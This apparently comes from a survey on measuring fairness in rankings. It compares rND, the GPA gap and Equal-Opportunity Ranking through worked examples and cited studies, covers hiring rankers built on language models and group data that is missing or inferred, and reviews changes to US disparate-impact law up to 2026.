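Later work casts doubt on whether gradient reversal removes group information at all. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods, including a gradient-reversal classifier and a flow-based method, on six datasets. They used software that automatically searches for the best predictive model to try to predict people's groups from the supposedly fair representations. They trained about 225,000 models and ran the search about 110,000 times.

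The software could still predict groups much better than chance from the gradient-reversal and flow representations, at many or all values of the trade-off weight. Yet the gradient-reversal classifier's decisions on COMPAS looked fair. The researchers suggest this may be because the final step, from representation to decision, is weak. When group and label are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label badly will also treat the groups more alike.

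They also prove that some networks can't remove the information. If every layer turns different inputs into different outputs, the representation contains as much information about the group as the original data. The proof covers networks that use certain common functions between layers, including tanh, which the 2020 rankers used. It doesn't cover networks that keep adding new random noise or round their numbers heavily, and these removed most group information in the experiments. The 2020 rankers also add noise, but the theorem probably still applies to them because the program draws the noise once and reuses it.

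Earlier checks were less demanding. The 2020 study measured the accuracy of simple predictors, which was often close to that of always guessing the larger group. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* found that the improvement was very small when measured by AUC instead.

### Gradient reversal for job applications

In a hiring test, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with an unbiased score and a score biased by gender. They trained on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would have to, and kept the unbiased ones for testing. Nine language models turned the applicants' biographies into numbers.

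The researchers measured parity by the ratio of women to men in the top 100. For each gender, they also measured the share of people with top-100 unbiased scores whom the ranker placed in the top 100. The difference between the two shares, called the recall gap, measures disparate mistreatment at a single cut-off.

With the original biographies, gradient reversal improved both measures for all nine language models. With RoBERTa, the number of women in the top 100 rose from 23 to 40, and the recall gap fell from 0.55 to 0.21. It makes sense that the measures improved together, because the reported shares imply that 51 women and 49 men belonged in the top 100. The base rates were too similar to create much conflict between parity and accuracy.

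When the biographies contained no names, pronouns or other explicit signs of gender, gradient reversal helped by one measure but not by the other for three of the nine language models. With BERT, the number of women in the top 100 rose from 42 to 43, but the recall gap grew from 0.15 to 0.23 because the model found five more of the men who belonged there and only one more of the women.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also avoided choosing settings by a single sum. They tried several weights for fairness and discarded any result if another had both lower prediction error and a smaller difference between men's and women's scores. They then limited error to 30% above that of the model chosen for accuracy alone, or 10% for the biographies without explicit signs of gender, and picked the model within that limit that had the smallest difference in scores. This rule doesn't limit the recall gap,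 which an employer couldn't calculate without unbiased scores.

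## Which measure to rely on

The choice between rND and the GPA gap depends mainly on how far one trusts the labels. On one view, an auditor should check who holds the top places without using the labels, because labels record past disadvantage. A performance review may reflect a manager's prejudice, for example, and an exam mark may reflect a poor school. On the opposing view, the people being ranked really do differ in merit, sometimes on average between groups, and a ranker is fair if its mistakes fall equally on the groups.

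Both positions rest on factual assumptions. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026) use "we're all equal" to mean the assumption that true skill doesn't depend on group, so any group difference in perceived skill comes from bias. They regard this assumption as necessary for measures of group fairness. The case for equal errors assumes instead that the labels are accurate.

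Better data can settle only part of this disagreement. If group A's members went to worse schools and know less as a result, accurate labels will record the difference, and the two sides will still disagree about whether the employer should make up for it.

### Two mislabelled applicants

Suppose the employer wrongly recorded two of group A's six unqualified members as unqualified. Group A's true base rate is then 0.6 instead of 0.4. The effect on the GPA gap depends on where the two people rank:

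| | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| rND | 0.50 | 0 |
| GPA gap with the recorded labels | 0 | 0.125 against B |
| True gap if the two are the highest-placed of the six | 0 | 0.03 against B |
| True gap if the two are the lowest-placed of the six | 0.17 against A | 0.06 against A |

In the last row, List 1 correctly orders 10 of the 12 pairs in which the qualified person is from group A and the unqualified person is from group B, and every pair in which the groups are reversed. List 2 correctly orders 9 of 12 pairs when the qualified person is from group A, and 26 of 32 when the qualified person is from group B. An auditor using the recorded labels would wrongly conclude that List 1 has no errors and that List 2 disadvantages group B.

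The last row is also the more worrying case in practice, because a ranker trained on labels that wrongly mark these two applicants as unqualified will tend to place similar people low. But correcting labels doesn't always support group A's case. If the two applicants are 14th and 16th on List 2, the true gap is 0.16 against group B, which is larger than the recorded gap.

rND stays the same throughout because it never uses the labels. That protects it from labelling mistakes, but it also means that rND can't tell us how much of List 1's imbalance comes from them. With the recorded labels, an error-free list gives group A 4 of the first 12 places, or 33%. With the corrected labels it gives group A 6 of the first 14, or 43%. The mislabelling therefore accounts for more than half of the shortfall from parity at the end of the qualified block.

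An auditor who doubts the labels can repeat this exercise by changing a plausible number of them and recalculating the gap. If the favoured group changes, as it does for List 2, the recorded gap is weak evidence of which group the ranker disadvantages.

### COMPAS

The choice is harder for the COMPAS data because there is no label that both sides accept. Cerrato and colleagues used the disputed risk score as the label, so a small GPA gap in their tests shows that a ranker departs from the COMPAS score about as often at the expense of one racial group as of the other. Suppose COMPAS rates a Black defendant who will not reoffend as a higher risk than a white defendant who will. A new ranker that reverses them gets the order right, but GPA counts the reversal as a mistake.

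Kallus and Zhou used recorded reoffending instead, which is a better label because it doesn't come from the program under dispute. It still depends on whom the police catch, so heavier policing of one group would make that group look more likely to reoffend.

rND avoids this problem but has another. Its target is the group's share of the defendants, which also depends on the police. If they arrest many low-risk Black people for minor offences, the Black share of the list rises. A ranking at parity would then give Black defendants a larger share of the high-risk places than their conduct warrants, and rND would be 0.

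A high place on the COMPAS list harms the person ranked, which changes how to read both measures. If List 2 ranked people for investigation and a plus sign meant guilty, its six cross-group errors would put innocent members of group A above guilty members of group B. These errors would harm group A, whereas on the employer's list they harmed group B, but the GPA gap is 0.125 in both cases.

Methods that promote the protected group need the same care. FA\*IR's minimum share would put more of group A under investigation unless the user sorted the list from the lowest risk to the highest. DELTR penalises a ranking only when the protected group gets too little exposure, so it would not penalise an investigation list that gave the group too much.

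### Biased judgements with a known truth

Some experiments avoid the dispute over labels by using data where the truth is known. Ahnert and colleagues do this in a published version of *Fair Pairs*, a study of rankings built from pairwise judgements. In their simulation, true skill has the same distribution in both groups, but judges underestimate the skill of one group's members.

They tried three ways of choosing whom to compare: picking people at random, picking three times as many from the disadvantaged group, and favouring people who had already done well. Only the last made the errors noticeably worse for the disadvantaged group, because members of that group reached the top less often and so were compared less often.

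Picking more people from the disadvantaged group improved its exposure under two of the four ranking methods. With one of them, RankCentrality, exposure improved because the method pushed the group's members to both ends of the list. The exposure formula gives so much weight to the top that the group's average looked fairer, even though many of its members had moved to the bottom. Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on this effect.

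FA\*IR reduced both the difference in exposure and the overall error, especially when combined with GNNRank, a ranking method based on a neural network. But this combination tended to widen the difference between the two groups' errors. That sounds like evidence that improving representation creates disparate mistreatment, but the formula suggests a different explanation. For each group G, the researchers calculate:

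D(G) = √(weight of wrongly ordered pairs involving G / weight of all pairs involving G)

The weight of a pair is the squared difference between the two people's true skills. A pair with one member from each group counts towards both groups' errors, whichever person the mistake harms. When the groups have the same size and skills, the difference D(A) − D(B) can therefore come only from mistakes within the groups. FA\*IR doesn't change the order within a group.

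Suppose that mistakes within groups contribute 0.04 to the fraction for group A and 0.01 for group B, and mistakes across groups add 0.12 to both. The errors are √0.16 = 0.40 and √0.13 = 0.36, a difference of 0.04. If re-ranking removed every cross-group mistake, the errors would fall to 0.20 and 0.10. Both groups would be better off, but the difference would grow to 0.10. The GPA gap would be 0 because it ignores pairs within groups, so the re-ranking would look fair by the GPA gap but less fair than before by the difference in errors.

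Fairness-Aware PageRank divides its scores equally between the groups. In the simulation, it slightly overshot equal exposure, but it brought the ranking closer to the true one than any other method that didn't use re-ranking.

The researchers then used real judgements from crowdworkers, who had looked at pairs of photographs and picked the older person. They worked out the true ages from public records. The women in the photographs were younger on average, so the assumption that "we're all equal" was false. The researchers therefore kept equal numbers of men and women of each age, which left 4,806 photographs. The crowdworkers still tended to judge women younger than men of the same age. Ordinary methods put too many men near the top of the ranking and made more errors about women.

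This time Fairness-Aware PageRank made the errors worse, both overall and for women. Ahnert and colleagues attribute this partly to the bias being much smaller than in the simulation. These results give the case for representation only qualified support, because correcting a list towards parity makes it more accurate if the groups really are equal and the judges are strongly biased, but can make it less accurate if the bias is weak.

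### Language models that rank applicants

The recruitment test by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also had trustworthy labels, but its representation and error measures still gave conflicting results about gradient reversal for three of the nine language models when the biographies lacked explicit signs of gender. With BERT, an employer checking only representation would have seen a small improvement and missed the increase in the recall gap.

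Real employers can rarely calculate that gap, but they can run the top-k test from *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*. The test changes the demographic details on a CV and keeps the candidate's qualifications the same, so it needs no labels and no assumption about base rates. But it detects only the effect of the details the tester changes, so a language model could still mark down a hobby or a college that is more common in one group without the test detecting it.

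### Missing and inferred group data

Both rND and the GPA gap require knowing who belongs to which group, which organisations often don't know. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race. Public data may also become scarcer. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a 60-year-old reporting rule. The rule requires companies with at least 100 employees to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories. These reports cover employees and not applicants, so they can't show whether a particular ranking was fair, but they help show where to look for unfairness.

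A common substitute is to infer group membership, for instance by guessing gender from first names or race from surnames and addresses. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its example, a recruiting tool ranks Bob, Charles, Alicia and Clair in that order, with both men above both women. A program that infers gender mistakes Charles for a woman and Clair for a man, so the order appears to be man, woman, woman, man. The men now seem to come first in two of the four cross-group pairs, which is perfect pairwise parity. With a cut-off every two places, rND falls from 1, the worst score, to 0.

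The same mistakes can hide a GPA gap. Suppose Bob and Alicia are qualified and the other two are not. The tool wrongly places Charles above Alicia, so accuracy is 0 when the better person is a woman and 1 when the better person is a man. With the inferred genders, Charles and Alicia both count as women, so their pair drops out of the cross-group comparison and the gap falls from 1 to 0.

Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that no correction can work in every case. They describe two situations that produce identical data:

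- Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, whatever a person's group. The program that infers groups assigns everyone with a score of at least 1 to one group and everyone else to the other, so its guesses are worthless. The ranking is fair.
- One group's scores are spread between 0 and 1 and the other's between 1 and 2. The program infers everyone's group correctly. The ranking is as unfair as possible.

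An auditor sees only the scores and the inferred groups, which are the same in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, she needs to know something about how the program makes mistakes.

Correction becomes possible if the mistakes have nothing to do with a person's score once we know the person's true group. Let p be the share of group B that the program wrongly assigns to group A, and w the share of group A that it wrongly assigns to group B. If group A's true share of the top i is s, its expected inferred share is:

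s(1 − w) + (1 − s)p = p + (1 − p − w)s

The same formula applies to the whole list, so subtracting one from the other cancels the first p. The inferred gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − p − w, so dividing the inferred gap by this number recovers the true gap. If the program misclassifies 15% of each group, the multiplier is 0.7, and with groups of equal size an rND of 0.50 would appear as about 0.35 on a long list. These mistakes always shrink the gap, so they make an unfair ranking look fairer.

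Ghazimatin and colleagues derive a different correction for rankings in which the score depends on the inferred group rather than the true one. They leave out GPA and similar measures that count errors.

### Estimating shares without identifying people

*Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* instead estimates how many members of each group are in the top i without deciding which group each person belongs to. Counting a classifier's predictions gives a biased estimate, but the classifier's known error rates can correct it. If the classifier recognises 80% of women, mistakes 10% of men for women, and labels 38% of the top 50 as women, the corrected share of women is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40.

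A classifier's error rates on search results may differ from its general error rates, because search results aren't a random sample. The researchers therefore run the same query on a separate collection where the groups are known, and measure the error rates on those results. Their best method, KDEy, uses the classifier's full range of probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

They tested it on 97 queries about Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 labelled articles available for the correction. The table gives the average error in rND:

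| Method | Africa or elsewhere | Women or others | Before 1900 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEy | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Counting predictions | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Ghazimatin and colleagues' corrections | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Copying the shares from the labelled results | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.040 |

These errors are on an unusual scale because the researchers divide by the sum of the weights instead of the worst possible score, which makes rND a weighted average of the gaps in share. On this scale, List 1 would score 0.17 instead of 0.50. An error of 0.011 means the estimated gap is off by about one percentage point on average, which is accurate enough for most audits.

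Simple counting did almost as well as KDEy, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the three characteristics. The standard deviations of the errors were larger than their averages for all three, so the estimate for a single query can be much further off than average. KDEy's advantage was clearer for characteristics with more than two groups, where the researchers used rKL.

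An employer could use this approach with applicants who volunteer their details, as long as the volunteers resemble the other applicants in their group. The approach doesn't directly give a GPA gap, because the groups' shares of the top i don't show which qualified people rank below which unqualified ones. When group data are missing, there is therefore much better evidence for estimating representation than for estimating unequal errors.

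### Unequal uncertainty

A ranker can also have more data on one group than on another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The ranker has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 0.1 chance. These probabilities are correct on average in both groups.

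Admissions staff who read applications in order of probability will fill the class from the 1,000 strong applicants in the majority group. They will never open a minority application, although about 200 minority applicants are qualified.

The GPA gap doesn't reveal the shortage of minority applicants in the top 500. The 200 qualified minority applicants rank above 8,910 of the 9,010 unqualified majority applicants, an accuracy of 0.99. Of the 990 qualified majority applicants, 900 rank above all the unqualified minority applicants and 90 rank below them, an accuracy of 0.91. The gap of 0.08 makes the ranker appear to favour the minority slightly, but the qualified minority applicants and the 8,910 people they outrank are all far too low on the list to be admitted. rND detects the shortage because the minority group's share of the top 500 is 0 and its share of the applicants is 17%.

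But proportional representation isn't what Rastogi and Joachims recommend. Their criterion, Equal-Opportunity Ranking (EOR), requires the top k to contain the same fraction of each group's expected qualified members, for every k. If pᵢ is person i's probability of being qualified:

(Σ pᵢ over group A in the top k) / (Σ pᵢ over all of group A) = (Σ pᵢ over group B in the top k) / (Σ pᵢ over all of group B)

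They compare this with a lottery among the qualified applicants, in which each group would win places in proportion to its number of qualified members. An exact match is often impossible, so their algorithm keeps the two close.

To fill the 500 places under this criterion, the college would admit about 416 majority and 84 minority students, which is 42% of the qualified people in each group. It would have to read about 460 majority and 840 minority applications, or 1,300 in all. That is far more than the 560 or so it would read if it went strictly by probability, but far fewer than the 5,000 or so it would read if it chose applications at random.

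Rastogi and Joachims's other example is a medical trial with four places and two groups of candidates. One group has 17 members with good medical records, the other has 8 members with poor ones, and each is expected to include four eligible candidates.

| Rule for the top four | Expected eligible, good records | Expected eligible, poor records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
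| Proportional to group size | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| EOR | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Proportional selection gives the group with poor records fewer places because it is smaller, although it has just as many expected eligible people.

When the labels are certain, EOR compares the share of each group's qualified members above every cut-off. These shares stay nearly equal in List 1, because every three places in its qualified block contain one of group A's four qualified members and two of group B's eight. They don't in List 2, where the top eight places include all of group A's qualified members but only half of group B's. EOR therefore agrees with the GPA gap on these two lists, but like rND it takes account of cut-offs near the top.

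EOR depends on labels as much as GPA does. Rastogi and Joachims assume that the probabilities are correct on average within each group and that reviewers judge candidates without bias. If past reviewers undervalued group A, a ranker trained on their decisions will underestimate how many of the group's members are qualified, and EOR will give the group too few places.

### What US law asks for

US employment law considers both outcomes and qualifications, at different stages of a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the office that advises the federal government on legal questions, describes three steps:

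1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The first step can use the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. If the employer interviews the first ten people on List 1, the selection rates are 30% and 70%, a ratio of 0.43, so the list fails. List 2 has a ratio of 1, so it passes.

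The four-fifths rule resembles rND with a single cut-off, except that it shows which group is behind. When the groups are the same size, a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 means that the disadvantaged group holds 44% of the places, about 6 percentage points below parity. The rule is too strict for short lists. With ten applicants in each group and ten interviews in total, only an even split passes, and a randomly ordered list would fail 66% of the time. Courts have questioned the 80% threshold since the 1980s, and statistical tests are a common alternative.

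The business-necessity defence and the GPA gap both involve qualifications, but they test different things. The defence depends on whether the employer's criterion is related to the job, which the power company in *Griggs* failed to show. The GPA gap measures whether mistakes fall equally on both groups, taking the labels as given.

The third step resembles a search for a less unequal list that is just as accurate. The error-free list, whose rND is 0.09, is such an alternative to List 1, whose rND is 0.50. But an employer can't simply produce it by moving people according to their race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Re-ranking methods like FA\*IR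 use group membership directly, so a US employer who applied them to job candidates could face a claim of disparate treatment. Finding a different test with a smaller impact is legally safer.

### Changes since April 2025

In an executive order on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules and to remove them from their regulations. The order didn't change the Civil Rights Act or the court decisions that interpret it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money.

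The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines, including those of 1978, are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It would therefore allow disparate-impact claims only where there is statistical evidence of a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also says that tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

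This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which did not require intent, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. If courts accepted the opinion anyway, they would in effect presume that an employer's labels were good, and the employer could defend List 1 without checking whether "qualified" predicted performance.

The opinion has limited force for now. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law, and that it binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law.

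Federal agencies have continued to move away from disparate impact. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel office removed the 1978 guidelines from its rules on 31 July 2026, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines for review. Rescinding them would remove the best-known federal source of the four-fifths rule, but employers could still face lawsuits over unequal selection rates.

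### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the largest share for any group, and the law sets no minimum for this ratio.

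In a ranking of twenty people, those who score above the median are the top ten. The impact ratio is therefore 0.43 for List 1 and 1 for List 2, the same as under the four-fifths rule with ten interviews. This ratio also resembles rND with one cut-off, but the cut-off is always in the middle of the list, however few people the employer plans to interview. Like rND with cut-offs every ten places, it therefore does not detect the disparity in a list where group B has the first five places and group A has the next five.

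The ratio doesn't use labels either. List 4 also scores 1, although the members of group A in its top ten are all unqualified. An employer could publish that result and comply with the audit requirement without anyone checking whether the tool ranks qualified people first.
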